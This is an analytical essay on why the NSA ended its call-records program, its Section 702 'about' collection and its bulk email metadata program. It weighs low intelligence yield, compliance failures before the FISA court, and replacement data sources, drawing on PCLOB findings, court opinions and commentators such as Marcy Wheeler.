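The NSA often judges a collection program by the number of reports that analysts write from it. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board counted 15 reports over four years that used this program's records, in whole or in part. The program cost just over $100 million in total, which is nearly $7 million per report. The agency received about 1.1 billion records between 2016 and 2018, or roughly 75 million per report.

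The NSA itself called the total of fifteen reports extremely low. It did not expect call records to produce as many reports as a program that collected the content of messages, but it told the board that a program of similar length and cost should have produced "thousands or tens of thousands". In the statement attached to the board's report, Klein gave a lower figure, hundreds or thousands. Over the same period, the NSA issued 12,474 reports about Americans that drew on Section 702, as well as others from that source that were not about Americans.

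Three of the 15 reports followed attacks. One was about a man who wounded four people with a machete at a restaurant in Columbus, Ohio, in February 2016, and two were about the mass shooting at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando that June. The other 12 were about people the NSA suspected of links to terrorism, including a possible recruiter for the Islamic State (ISIS) and an American fighting abroad for a terrorist group.

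The reports mostly consisted of charts of a person's contacts. They mixed call records from the program with information from other sources, including collection under Executive Order 12333, so a reader could not easily tell what the program had added. The NSA and the FBI had to review some of the reports together to find out.

The FBI then compared all 15 with its own information:

| What the FBI found | Reports |
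|---|---|
| It already had the information in its files | 11 |
| It had obtained the same information through other legal powers | 2 |
| The report gave it new information | 2 |

One of the two useful reports led the FBI to open a foreign intelligence investigation. The other helped agents vet a person, and they then decided to take no further action. The program therefore cost about $50 million for each report that gave the FBI new information, and more than $100 million for the only investigation it led to.

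These averages include the cost of building the system, which the NSA could not recover by stopping, so they don't show what another year would have cost. A count of reports is also a crude measure, since a single report could in principle prevent an attack. And deciding not to investigate someone has some value, because it frees agents for other work.

Still, the details make the program look weaker than the total does. According to the public version of the board's report, the investigation used first-hop information from the program and information from another legal authority. The FBI can get a suspect's first-hop contacts with an ordinary grand-jury subpoena, and it can map a wider network by seeking further court orders as new contacts emerge. The NSA's system could do this faster and on a larger scale, but the published record contains no clear case in which second-hop information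 changed an investigation's outcome.

Nobody seems to have checked the reports' value while the program was running. Readers of NSA reports can send feedback, but neither the NSA nor the FBI knew of any from that time on whether these reports had helped. The FBI briefed the board on its findings between June and October 2019, after the last order had expired. The NSA could count its reports when it decided to stop, but it may not have known how few of them had told the FBI anything new.

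The number of search terms analysts used to query the records could rise without the program becoming more useful. The official count of terms associated with Americans rose from 22,360 in 2016 to 164,682 in 2018. But analysts often ran a batch of terms through several databases at once, and the batch could include email addresses or other identifiers that would never appear in a phone record.

The public heard little of this while Congress was debating renewal. In *Testimony in Support of Increased Transparency and Reform of FISA Surveillance*, the Project On Government Oversight complained that the NSA had repeatedly called the program valuable but had refused to say whether it had helped discover or disrupt any threat.

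### Which cause mattered most

Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, announced the halt to four senior senators in a letter dated 14 August 2019. He wrote that the decision balanced the program's intelligence value, its costs, and concerns about compliance and the accuracy of the data, but he did not say which of these had mattered most.

The errors best explain why the NSA gave up the program when it did. They forced the agency to delete three years of records in 2018, and they returned within months. They also made the program less valuable, because analysts who knew about them hesitated to rely on its records alone. But errors alone had not made the NSA give up a program before. In 2009, when the FISA court found much more serious breaches in the bulk program, the agency reviewed its whole system and fought to keep the program. Even after deleting the records in 2018, the NSA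 at first kept collecting.

The low yield explains why the agency did not make the same effort again. The program had produced about one report for every six court orders, too few to justify rebuilding the companies' systems or checking their data. Orders had also fallen from 40 in 2017 to 14 in 2018, which suggests that demand was weakening, although the data problems that year could also have discouraged use.

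Changes in how people communicate probably explain much of the low yield. The NSA told PCLOB that phone records were unlikely to reveal a suspect's whole social network because they left out other ways of communicating. A message sent through an app travels as internet data and leaves no call record with the phone company. The encryption used by many of these apps was not the main obstacle, since the program never collected the content of communications.

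Landau and Lubin add that terrorism had changed. When the NSA began collecting phone records in 2001, al-Qaeda's leaders planned attacks centrally and gave operatives detailed instructions, often by phone. ISIS relied much more on online propaganda to inspire people who might never speak to one of its members. Landau and Lubin cite research that found an average of 1.2 attackers per attack in the United States between 2003 and 2017. Following a lone attacker's phone contacts is unlikely to lead to a commander abroad.

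The reports on Columbus and Orlando fit this argument. In both cases, a single attacker had already struck when the NSA began to trace contacts. Checking for accomplices was still reasonable, but the FBI had other ways to do it. Landau and Lubin also point out that the government would have grounds for an ordinary FISA warrant on an American who came home after fighting for ISIS, and only about 300 Americans had gone to fight in Syria and Iraq.

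Landau and Lubin conclude that call records had lost nearly all their value before Congress passed the act in 2015, and they blame Congress for failing to find this out. The program's later results support them, but in 2015 officials could reasonably have hoped that access to more phone companies would improve the yield. Congress could still have asked for evidence of this before it paid for a new system.

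If the program had already lost its value by 2015, the NSA took more than three years to act on that. The board had the impression that the agency felt it had to use every available power against terrorism, in case one of them revealed a plot it would otherwise miss. An official who closes a program risks being blamed for the next attack, while the cost of a marginal program is spread across a large budget. Because of the errors, keeping this program also meant sending more notices to the FISA court and spending more staff time on bad records.

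Congress's deadline probably helped too, because the government had to decide in 2019 whether to ask for the power again. The courts put much less pressure on the agency. After the Snowden leak, Americans could show that the bulk program had probably collected their records. Few people could show the same for a program aimed at a few dozen targets a year. PCLOB thought a constitutional challenge would probably fail for that reason, unless prosecutors used the records in a criminal case.

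### What the board's members disagreed about

Klein told the Senate in November 2019 that the evidence supported the NSA's decision to stop. Board members disagreed mostly about what else their review should cover and what Congress should learn from the program.

The majority concluded that the program had been constitutional, relying on *Smith v. Maryland*, in which the Supreme Court held that the government does not conduct a search under the Fourth Amendment when it collects the numbers a person dials. The Court had recently given more protection to records of a phone's location in *Carpenter v. United States*, but the act did not let the NSA collect those records. The majority also noted that the Court had expressly left *Smith* in force.

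Two members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, Ed Felten and Travis LeBlanc, questioned whether this analysis was useful. They thought the board should spend its limited time and resources on other matters, because the NSA had suspended the program, the public knew its main features, and the FISA court had supervised it. The majority answered that Congress was considering whether to renew the power, which would allow the program to restart. Many of the facts had been secret until the board's review, and some still were.

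Felten and LeBlanc had a point about priorities, since a constitutional ruling on past collection would not have made the program more useful. But the majority was right that the question still mattered, because the executive branch was asking for the power back.

Another view on the board was that Congress had limited the program's usefulness by tying the law to telephony. The act defined call detail records in terms of phone numbers, SIM cards, handsets and calling cards, so the NSA could not use the power to follow people as they moved to messaging apps.

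This helps to explain the low yield, but a broader law would not necessarily have saved the program. The NSA could already collect internet messages under Section 702 when the target was a foreigner abroad. A wider records power would mainly have helped with contacts between people inside the United States, where the objections to collection were strongest. The NSA would also have had to combine records from many more companies that each kept them differently. It had not been able to do this reliably even with the phone companies.

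### The administration tried to keep the power

In the letter announcing the halt, Coats also supported renewing the parts of the law that were due to expire, including the power behind the program, because the administration wanted to keep the legal option. But the NSA, which ran the program, had recommended letting it go, according to an April 2019 Wall Street Journal report cited by Landau and Lubin.

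This was not necessarily inconsistent, because a government can decide that a tool is not worth its present cost and still want permission to use it later, especially if it expects its targets to change their habits again. But by renewing the authority, Congress would have authorized a program that had cost over $100 million and led to one investigation, with no clear plan for fixing its data. It would also have let the executive branch and the FISA court decide whether to restart the program.

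According to FCW, senior members of both parties had signaled that they wanted to end the call-records power, though the other expiring provisions still had strong support. In March 2020 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have renewed those provisions and abolished the call-records power. The Senate did not act on it before 15 March, when the power expired along with the other provisions. The Senate passed an amended bill in May, but the two chambers never agreed on a final version.

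## Broken rules before a court: the end of "about" collection

In 2009 the NSA broke the central rule of its phone-records program and successfully fought in court to keep the program. In 2017 the same court faulted it for breaking a rule on searches of intercepted internet messages, and this time the agency gave up part of the collection. The rule covered what analysts did with messages the NSA already held, but the agency resolved the problem by collecting fewer messages.

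### How the NSA came to hold other people's emails

Suppose the NSA is targeting a man in Yemen and uses his email address as a selector. His cousin in Jordan emails a friend in Detroit and includes the man's address so that the friend can write to him. Neither the cousin nor the friend is a target. As the email crosses a backbone cable in the United States, the NSA's equipment finds the address in the text and copies the whole message.

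The government disclosed "about" collection to the FISA court in 2008, in its first application under Section 702. It later argued that this was the only way to get some valuable messages. Marcy Wheeler's *The Problems with Rosemary Collyer's Shitty Upstream 702 Opinion*, on emptywheel, gives the example of forwarded emails that involve a target. The NSA collected phone calls only if they were to or from a target's number.

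Section 702 forbids the government from intentionally collecting a message if it knows the sender and all the recipients are in the United States. The NSA therefore filtered upstream traffic to keep only messages with at least one end abroad. But an email travels in several legs, and the data attached to each leg shows only the internet addresses at that leg's two ends. An email from Detroit to Chicago can pass through a computer in another country, and on that leg it looks like international traffic. If it also mentioned a target's address, the NSA's equipment would collect it.

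The equipment also collected messages that had nothing to do with any target, because internet services often send several messages together. Suppose a mail service sends a woman in Chicago 20 emails in one batch, and one of them mentions the address in Yemen. The NSA's equipment generally could not distinguish a batch from a single message, so it collected all 20, even if the other 19 were from her doctor, her employer and her sister in Ohio.

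The NSA had been collecting these bundles since before 2008, but the government did not tell the court about them until 2 May 2011, in a letter it called a "clarification". In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* of 3 October 2011, Judge John Bates wrote that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major collection program. The earlier disclosures concerned the bulk collection of phone records and internet metadata.

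To find out how many domestic messages it held, the NSA had people examine a random sample of 50,440 transmissions from the first half of 2011. About a tenth of them, 5,081, were bundles, and ten of those bundles contained at least one purely domestic message. The shares were small, but the NSA had collected more than 13 million transmissions in those six months. Bates used the sample to estimate yearly totals:

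| Upstream internet collection, per year | Estimate |
|---|---|
| All transmissions, single messages and bundles | About 26.5 million |
| Bundles to or from a target's account | 300,000 to 400,000 |
| Bundles to or from the account of a non-target abroad | At least 1.3 million |
| Bundles to or from the account of a non-target in the United States | 7,000 to 8,000 |
| Bundles whose account holder the NSA could not identify or locate | 97,000 to 140,000 |
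| Bundles with at least one purely domestic message | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| Single domestic messages that mentioned a selector | Up to 46,000 |

The last figure is an upper limit. The NSA's reviewers did not at first check the single messages for domestic ones, and after a further review the agency still did not give the court an estimate of how many there were. It said only that domestic messages should be no more common among the single messages than among the bundles. Bates therefore applied the rate for bundles, 10 in 5,081 or about 0.2 percent, to the roughly 11.9 million single messages and got 23,000 in six months.

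### What the court required in 2011

Bates found that the NSA's rules for handling bundles violated both FISA and the Fourth Amendment. He did not object in principle to collecting them, because the technology made that unavoidable, as the legal publication Lawfare noted in its summary. Under the NSA's plan, an analyst who opened a bundle and found an unrelated American's email would leave the bundle unmarked in a database where other analysts could read it. The NSA would keep the bundle for at least five years, and would destroy it earlier only if an analyst noticed a purely domestic message inside.

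Bates approved the rest of the Section 702 collection. For the bundles, he gave the government 30 days to correct the rules or stop that part of the collection. The government chose to correct them, and he accepted its new rules in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* of 30 November 2011:

- The NSA had to put the riskiest bundles in a restricted database. These were the ones whose account holder seemed to be in the United States or could not be located.
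- Only specially trained analysts could open that database, and they had to destroy any bundle in which they found a purely domestic message.
- Before using a message from any bundle, an analyst had to check where its sender and recipients were and whether it concerned a selector. If it did not, and it was to or from an American, the NSA could use it only to protect someone from an immediate threat to life.
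- The NSA could keep upstream internet data for two years instead of five.

A rule about searching the data turned out to matter more. Until 2011 the NSA was not allowed to search Section 702 data for a particular American, for example by entering that person's email address. The government was relaxing this restriction for most of the data that year, but in August it told the court that it would not run such searches on upstream data. The November rules banned those searches outright, and the court relied on the ban when it approved the rules. Upstream collection then continued without interruption.

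### Five years of forbidden searches

The ban depended on analysts remembering it and realizing when an identifier belonged to an American. Some of the NSA's tools searched several databases at once and included upstream data unless the analyst excluded it. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court later observed that excluding upstream data by default would have made compliance easier. Wheeler found signs of the problem in official compliance reports covering the second half of 2013, and wrote that the NSA had declined to consider a technical fix.

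In January 2016 the NSA's inspector general finished a report on searches made in the first three months of 2015. It covered only some of the agency's systems, and only searches for Americans abroad whom the government was already watching under other parts of FISA. Even within those limits, the inspector general found that analysts had repeatedly broken the ban. The government blacked out the numbers before it published the court's opinion.

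The government applied to renew its Section 702 certifications on 26 September 2016 and proposed no change to upstream collection. Judge Rosemary Collyer held a hearing on 4 October that covered compliance problems, but officials did not mention the inspector general's report or a separate review by the NSA's compliance office. On 24 October, two days before Collyer's deadline for a decision, they told the court that analysts had broken the ban far more often than the court knew.

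The government filed a written notice on the day of the deadline, adding that the problem appeared to be widespread in every period under review. At a hearing that day, Collyer blamed the earlier silence on an institutional "lack of candor" at the NSA. She called the searches "a very serious Fourth Amendment issue" and extended her review to 31 January.

Paul Morris, an NSA lawyer, later gave senators a milder explanation, which Wheeler quotes in emptywheel's *NSA's Unsatisfying Response to Rosemary Collyer's "Lack of Candor" Accusations* (2017). He said the agency had not known the full scale of the problem at the first hearing. By his account, the inspector general finished a follow-up review two or three weeks later, and the NSA reported the results as soon as it understood them. Morris thought the judge was really expressing frustration.

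Wheeler replied that in January 2017 the government was still telling the court that the follow-up was unfinished. The dates support her, since the inspector general's first report was almost nine months old when officials appeared before Collyer on 4 October. Collyer had complained specifically that the officials did not mention the reviews, and they could have done so without knowing the final numbers.

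On 3 January the NSA told the court that human error was the main cause and that the design of its search tools had contributed. It also disclosed that the reviews had left out systems that could search upstream data but did not connect to its system for auditing searches. On 27 January the government said it could not fully answer the court's questions and asked for another extension, to 26 May. Collyer gave it until 28 April.

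The NSA's inspector general found substantially fewer forbidden searches in early 2016 than in early 2015, and the agency had since retrained analysts and changed its most common tools. But on 17 March 2017, almost five months after the first disclosure, the NSA was still compiling a list of the systems that held upstream data and the tools that could search them, though it said the list was nearly complete.

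On 7 April, after proposing its solution, the government told the court about another problem. The NSA had mislabeled some upstream messages as coming from service providers, so analysts trying to avoid upstream data could have searched these messages for Americans without knowing it. The NSA had taken eleven months to report the mistake, partly, it said, because it was working on a remedy. Collyer found this unpersuasive because agencies are supposed to send the court a preliminary notice while they are still investigating.

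Other safeguards from 2011 had also worked badly. Between April 2015 and January 2016, a technical error made the NSA collect messages from accounts that only partly matched a selector. The same error may have kept some bundles out of the restricted database. The NSA had never trained any analysts to use that database, and Wheeler saw this as a sign that the agency did not take the 2011 restrictions seriously. But if staff obeyed the rule that only trained analysts could use the database, the NSA had gained no intelligence from the bundles in it, the ones that had worried Bates most.

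The 2017 opinion also describes violations of a different rule. The NSA had to approve an American's identifier before analysts could use it to search any Section 702 data. The agency examined six months of searches made with one tool for Americans it was already watching under other parts of FISA, and estimated that about 85 percent of those searches had broken the rules.

### What the NSA gave up and what it got

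On 30 March 2017, the government proposed to remove the main reason for the ban by limiting upstream collection to messages to or from a target. It could have asked Collyer for more time instead and kept tracking down search tools. The new rules applied to everything collected after 17 March, so the NSA had probably stopped "about" collection roughly two weeks before it filed them and six weeks before it told the public.

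The NSA could still collect a bundle, but only when it could be sure that a target's account had sent or received it. If the agency collected an "about" message anyway, it had to destroy the message on discovery, and the government had to report the collection to the court as a compliance incident.

The NSA also had to put older upstream internet data out of analysts' reach and then destroy it, which the government said could take up to a year. This made the unfinished list of search tools matter less, because analysts could no longer use the tools on that data. Backup copies and data the government needed in lawsuits were exempt. The NSA also kept what it had already produced from the messages, including intelligence reports, transcripts and information that supported applications for more surveillance.

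Wheeler asked how the agency could promise to destroy data when it had not finished locating it. The promise covered only "institutionally managed" databases, a term the government had not defined. Collyer noticed this and told the government to report by 2 June on any data it meant to leave out because it was not in such a database.

She approved the whole package on 26 April. She also lifted the ban on using Americans' identifiers to search upstream data, but only for messages collected under the narrower rules. She reasoned that without "about" messages, upstream collection resembled collection from service providers, and the NSA could already search that data this way. The agency does not need a warrant, but it has to approve each American identifier internally and record why a search is reasonably likely to return foreign intelligence. The Justice Department and the Office of the Director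 of National Intelligence can check its reasons afterwards.

In 2011 upstream collection supplied roughly 9 percent of the more than 250 million internet communications that the NSA obtained each year under Section 702, and "about" messages were only part of that 9 percent. The agency has not said how many messages it lost in 2017, including messages to or from targets that its filters could not separate from "about" messages. Its announcement on 28 April said that the changes would "retain the upstream collection that provides the greatest value to national security".

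In June 2017, the heads of the intelligence agencies and the Justice Department's second-ranking official told the Senate that the searches mattered to the agencies because they let an analyst find messages linking an American to a foreign target without reading everything (Coats, Rogers and colleagues, 2017, *Joint Statement for the Record*). Senator Angus King, who supported Section 702, objected at the hearing that the Fourth Amendment should still require a warrant before officials search for an American in messages the government already holds.

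Wheeler thought Collyer had given away far too much. By Wheeler's account, the NSA had ignored the ban for years and Collyer had responded by making the forbidden searches legal. In 2009 Judge Walton had twice cut off part of the NSA's incoming data because the agency broke rules, and Bates had threatened to treat the agency's use of wrongly collected messages as illegal wiretapping until it destroyed them. Collyer imposed no comparable penalty and let the agency keep reports based on the old data.

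Wheeler also argued that Collyer had misunderstood the ban. Collyer justified lifting it by citing Bates's concerns about bundles, but Bates had banned searches of all upstream data, including single messages. This may make little difference in practice. The NSA had collected the single domestic messages only because they mentioned a selector, so ending "about" collection should stop most of them. Wheeler accepted that the change would seem to fix the problem if the NSA's selectors were limited to emails and texts, but she worried about less typical selectors, such as an encryption key that several people might use.

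Her complaint about how the court reached its decision is harder to answer. Since 2015 the law has required the court to appoint an outside lawyer in cases that raise a new or significant legal question, unless it finds an appointment inappropriate. Collyer faced an important constitutional question but heard only from the government. Wheeler found no sign that Collyer had considered appointing anyone, and guessed that too little time was left before the April deadline.

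The result for Americans was mixed. The NSA stopped collecting the purely domestic messages that Bates had estimated at up to tens of thousands a year. But it could now search for Americans in the upstream messages it still collected, which included Americans' conversations with foreign targets.

### Did the NSA have a choice?

The NSA presented the change as its own decision. In a shorter statement issued the same day, the NSA (2017) said it "was legally allowed to retain" the "about" messages it was going to delete. The court still considered "about" collection lawful when it approved the end of the practice. Collyer wrote in her opinion that she did not question the propriety of the collection under the 2011 safeguards, and that her concerns came from the NSA's failure to follow them.

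Six weeks later, officials explained the decision more plainly. Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, said at the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Open Hearing on FISA Legislation* (2017) that ending "about" collection was "the most effective way to address the court's concerns". Morris told senators that the NSA had ended it "in order to remedy the compliance problem". The joint statement attributed the decision to "the Administration" and said that the review that led to it was a response to the forbidden searches.

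Coats also told the senators that the government had promptly notified the court and that audits had found error rates well below 1 percent. But Collyer had written that the government "too often" failed to report violations promptly. Coats's claim that officials had never found an intentional violation is consistent with her opinion, which described poor tools and careless searches but no deliberate spying on Americans.

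Wheeler wrote that by March the government had to end either "about" collection or the searches of upstream data, and that it chose to keep the searches. She was right that it could not go on as before, because Collyer would not approve rules that the NSA could not show it was following. But the agency could in principle have rebuilt its search tools to exclude upstream data automatically. That would have been slow, and the NSA could not be sure of success while it was still looking for all the tools.

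A refusal would probably not have ended Section 702 collection as a whole. In 2011 Bates rejected the rules for bundles, approved everything else, and let the government choose between fixing those rules and stopping the collection they covered. Collyer could have done the same, which would have put upstream collection at risk but not the much larger flow of messages from service providers.

The government had another reason to settle, though no official is known to have cited it. Section 702 was due to expire at the end of 2017, and Coats told the senators that permanent renewal was the intelligence agencies' top legislative priority. A ruling that the NSA's searches violated the Constitution would have hurt the case for renewal. After the settlement, Coats could describe the episode to Congress as an example of oversight that "works well".

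The NSA had faced a similar choice in 2011 and had kept the collection by promising new safeguards. By 2017 it had failed to follow them for more than five years, so another promise would have been less convincing. It also had a way to stop only part of the collection. In 2011 the government had told Bates only that the NSA "may have limited capability" to recognize bundles from a target's own account, but the 2017 rules depended on its ability to do so.

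This also helps explain why the phone-records crisis of 2009 ended differently. Officials had insisted then that they needed the whole archive, so the NSA had no obvious part to give up. In 2017 it could drop a small, troublesome part of its collection and keep almost everything else.

The decision therefore only partly fits the definition of restraint. The executive branch gave up lawful collection to meet a court deadline, and it received a wider power to search in return. The NSA would probably have carried on without that pressure. Analysts had been breaking the ban since at least 2013, and the government's September 2016 application would have continued "about" collection unchanged.

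### From the NSA's decision to a legal ban

At first, the statute did not stop the government from asking the court to approve "about" collection again. When Congress renewed Section 702 in January 2018, it prohibited the government from intentionally collecting "about" messages unless the government first obtained the FISA court's approval and gave Congress 30 days' written notice. A restart did not require a vote in Congress, which would have had to pass another law to prevent one. In an emergency, the government could start first and notify Congress within seven days. The government is not known to have used either route.

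Congress removed this exception in April 2024 through the *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*, leaving a ban with no way to restart the collection. By then the agencies had gone seven years without "about" collection under Section 702, so the ban took away an option, not an active program. But the ban is part of Section 702, which lapsed in June 2026, and it does not restrict collection under other authorities.

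The NSA's 2017 announcement had the same limit, since it covered only what the agency did under Section 702. Wheeler wrote that the NSA could still "accomplish the very same thing" under Executive Order 12333 by searching for selectors in traffic it intercepts abroad. Officials have not publicly confirmed that it does this. In a later post on emptywheel, she suspected that the NSA was still achieving the same effect as "about" collection without looking inside the content of emails. She inferred this from a comment by Morris, which is weaker evidence than a document or an admission.

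The cousin's email to Detroit could therefore still reach the NSA if it crossed a cable that the agency taps abroad. Neither the FISA court's approval in 2017 nor the later acts of Congress would prevent that.

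## Programs replaced by another source of the same data

The NSA shut down its bulk internet metadata program in December 2011. The agency's inspector general wrote that other sources could meet some of the same needs, and the agency had begun using one of them much more widely about a year before the program ended. There is less evidence that the NSA replaced "about" collection by searching traffic abroad, and nobody outside the government can confirm it.

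### Email records in bulk

The program collected the "to", "from", "cc" and "bcc" lines of emails, with their dates and times, from large American telecommunications companies. After President Bush halted it in March 2004, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly of the FISA court approved a new version that July. According to Georgetown Law's summary of her opinion, she held that the program complied with the First and Fourth Amendments, although she acknowledged that the volume of collection was "enormous" and that it would include data on Americans whom the FBI was not investigating.

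She accepted the government's argument that the whole archive was relevant to terrorism investigations because the NSA needed all of it to trace suspects' contacts. The government used the same argument two years later for the phone records. Judge John Bates described her reasoning in a later opinion of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court.

As in the phone program, analysts had to start each search from a vetted "seed", which in this case was an email or other internet account. They could share information about Americans with other agencies only if a designated NSA official found that it related to counterterrorism and that the recipient needed it to understand the intelligence.

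Internet metadata carried a legal risk that phone records did not. The number a person dials is easy to separate from the conversation that follows, but an internet address can contain part of the message. Bates gave the example of a web search, where the address often includes the search phrase. The court's orders therefore listed the categories of data the NSA could take. If its equipment took other data, the agency might be collecting content without a warrant.

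### Five years outside the limits

The NSA broke these limits from the start. Before the first order expired in 2004, the government told Kollar-Kotelly that the agency had collected more than she had allowed. The government blamed poor management and said that officials who understood her order had not explained it to the people carrying it out. The deputy secretary of defense, relying on the NSA's director, wrongly assured her that the agency had collected only the approved categories of data.

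The court then required the NSA's lawyers to check samples of the data at least twice in each 90-day period. In a separate incident, the government said a typographical error in its application had led to two months of unauthorized collection. It asked the court to correct the earlier orders retroactively. The court refused, and the NSA removed the data.

More violations came to light in 2009, during the crisis over the phone program. The NSA had let analysts search from accounts that nobody had properly vetted. It had also put search results in a database where about 47 analysts from the FBI, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center could see information about Americans that the NSA had not screened. Bates wrote that, as far as he could tell, the rule on passing such information to other agencies "was simply ignored".

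The NSA reviewed the whole program that year, and the government told the court that the agency's equipment collected only authorized metadata. Soon afterwards, the agency's lawyers discovered that the program had been collecting other types of data continuously since 2004. "Virtually every" record it had generated contained some of this data. Neither five years of periodic checks nor the review had detected the problem.

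Judge Reggie Walton doubted the merits of the government's next application, so the government did not file a final version and let the authority lapse in the fall of 2009. The following year it asked to restart collection and to gather what the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *FISA Docket PR-TT ---- (Bates, J.) (July 2010)* describes as "a much larger volume of metadata at a greatly expanded range of facilities". In July 2010 Judge Bates approved most of the collection it requested, but barred it from using the data it had previously taken without permission.

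When the program ended, it had been running again for at most 17 months, with broader powers than before. The NSA had just spent months persuading a skeptical court to grant those powers, so the violations alone are a weaker explanation for its decision to give them up.

### What officials said, and what the inspector general wrote

The public learned of the program in June 2013 from *NSA collected US email records in bulk for more than two years* (Greenwald and Ackerman, 2013). The government's spokesman said that the executive branch had ended the program for "operational and resource reasons" after an interagency review.

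The next day the NSA's director gave a fuller account in *Remarks by GEN Keith Alexander* (Alexander, 2013). He said that the program had not had enough value in stopping terrorist attacks, that ending it was "a choice that came from us", and that the agency also thought it "could better protect civil liberties and privacy" without the program. A year later the Office of the Director of National Intelligence said in *Newly Declassified Documents Regarding the Now-Discontinued NSA Bulk Electronic Communications Metadata* (2014) that Alexander had asked for a review of the program in 2011 and that the program was no longer meeting expectations. Neither account mentioned another source of the same data.

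The New York Times and its reporter Charlie Savage sued for the NSA inspector general's reports and obtained, among other documents, a five-page study of how the agency had destroyed the program's data. According to *File Says N.S.A. Found Way to Replace Email Program* (Savage, 2015), the study briefly gave four reasons for ending the program. The NSA had blacked out three of them. The readable one was that "other authorities can satisfy certain foreign intelligence requirements" that the program was meant to meet.

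Forrest (2016), the federal judge in *The New York Times Company v. National Security Agency*, quoted the passage around that list when she ruled on whether the NSA had to reveal the rest. The branch of the agency that runs collection had examined the program in early 2011 and found that, after the restart, it "was not producing valuable foreign intelligence information". The branch then listed four "limitations" that had contributed to this, the third of which was the existence of other sources.

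This supports the official account, because the NSA also found internally that the program produced little. But the spokesman, Alexander and the 2014 statement all left out a reason that the agency had written down at the time.

Forrest let the NSA keep the other three items secret. An NSA official had sworn that releasing them would reveal technical methods and help adversaries avoid surveillance, partly because the agency was still collecting some electronic metadata under other powers. He also swore that the NSA was not hiding violations of the law. Courts presume that such statements are made in good faith, and Forrest decided without reading the blacked-out text.

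### The two other sources

The first replacement was data the NSA gathered in bulk abroad. This data included many Americans' records because domestic internet traffic often crosses foreign cables, but for years the agency did not let analysts trace contacts through those records.

Suppose a suspect in Pakistan emails someone in Detroit, who emails someone in Chicago. Under the old practice, an analyst following the suspect's contacts had to stop at the Detroit address. In November 2007, a Justice Department official told the attorney general that the NSA wanted to keep following contacts through such addresses because they could lead back to foreigners. The defense secretary had already signed new procedures to allow this, and the attorney general approved them in January 2008.

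The NSA tested the new procedures in a pilot for a year and a half before introducing them widely in late 2010. emptywheel quotes an internal memo of January 2011 that let analysts trace contacts "from and through any selector, irrespective of nationality or location". It also said they could now analyze very large sets of metadata without checking whether every address was foreign. Analysts had used the method "to great benefit" during the pilot.

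Section 702 was the second replacement. The messages the NSA collected under it came with their metadata, so an analyst could see which Americans a target was in touch with and usually read what they wrote.

Both sources involved less supervision by the FISA court:

| | The court-approved program | Bulk data from abroad | Section 702 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose records the NSA got | Everyone on the chosen links | Everyone on the links it tapped | Targeted foreigners and people in contact with them |
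| Reason an analyst needed | Suspected link to a listed terrorist group | Any valid foreign intelligence purpose | A foreign target expected to yield foreign intelligence |
| What the FISA court approved | The program, about every 90 days | Nothing | The general procedures, once a year |

The executive branch wrote its own rules for data from abroad. *The NSA's New SIGINT Annex* (2021) explains that Executive Order 12333 lets the head of an agency set procedures for information about Americans if the attorney general approves them after consulting the director of national intelligence. The change that let analysts trace contacts through Americans did not need a judge's approval.

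The two sources probably did not replace everything. Neither would have included an email from Detroit to Chicago that stayed on American cables, between two people who had never written to a foreign target. Edgar (2015) wrote in *Bulk NSA Internet Program Shows the Complete Incoherence of Surveillance Law* that the two sources gave the NSA "all the data it needs". His view carries weight because he had been a privacy official in the intelligence director's office, but the inspector general's report was more cautious. It said the other sources met "certain" requirements and addressed "one of the original reasons" for the program, which was to find terrorists communicating with people in the United States.

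The NSA gained in other ways, because it could trace Americans' contacts in the foreign data for any foreign intelligence purpose, while the court had limited the old program to terrorism. Alexander's remark about civil liberties was true of the old program's archive, but by then the NSA had given its analysts more freedom to use Americans' records in the foreign data.

### Value, law or replacement?

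Peter Swire, a law professor who had served on President Obama's surveillance review group, gave the FISA court much of the credit for the end of the program. In Alston & Bird's *The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court*, he listed it among the results of the court's compliance decisions, though he noted that the NSA itself chose to stop.

Marcy Wheeler went further in emptywheel's *The NSA (Said It) Ate Its Illegal Domestic Content Homework* (2015), arguing that the NSA had realized the program amounted to illegal wiretapping. Bates had warned the agency in 2010 that knowingly keeping or using content it had no right to collect could be a crime, and he repeated the warning in his ruling on upstream collection on 3 October 2011. The NSA had erased the archive by 9 December, just as its last court order expired. From the length of the blacked-out dates, Wheeler inferred that Alexander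 approved the destruction in November, while the agency's lawyers were trying to save the upstream program.

She also pointed out that the inspector general could verify very little. The staff who handled incoming data had finished deleting it before his team arrived to inspect. He warned that the team lacked the access and technical resources to search the NSA's networks for copies that nobody had told it about.

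The timing fits Wheeler's theory, but it also has a simpler explanation. The NSA had decided not to renew the order and needed to dispose of the data before its authority to hold it expired. The finding that the program produced little dates from early 2011, months before Bates's October ruling, so the ruling is unlikely to have started the review. It may have made the NSA hurry, and one of the three secret items may concern the law.

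The best explanation combines the three causes. Officials told Savage anonymously that the new rules and Section 702 had made the program less valuable relative to its "expense and trouble". Much of that trouble came from the court, which after 2010 required a report every 30 days on what the NSA shared with other agencies. The agency had put up with similar demands in the phone program because its leaders thought those records irreplaceable, but it had substitutes for this program that came with fewer demands.

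The program may have seemed "low value" partly because analysts had already got the same data from another source. It restarted in the second half of 2010, just as the NSA was opening the foreign data to more analysts. An analyst who already has a suspect's contacts from a foreign cable learns nothing from seeing them again in a domestic archive.

### The senators who asked for evidence

Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, two members of the Senate Intelligence Committee, believe they had a part in the decision. They said in *Wyden, Udall Statement on the Disclosure of Bulk Email Records Collection* that they had spent much of 2011 pressing officials to show that the program worked. Officials "were unable to do so, and the program was shut down that year".

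Later in July 2013 the government declassified briefing papers that it had given Congress in December 2009 and February 2011. As Wyden noted, both described the email and phone programs as "unique in that they can produce intelligence not otherwise available to NSA". The 2009 paper called the programs "vital", but the 2011 paper called them only "important".

Given their dates, these claims look worse than Wyden said. The email program was not running in December 2009, because the government had let its authority lapse that fall. In February 2011, the NSA had just given its analysts much wider use of the foreign data, and its own staff were concluding, either by then or within months, that the email program produced nothing valuable. Officials could have believed in 2009 that the archive was unique, but it is harder to see how they could still have believed it in 2011.

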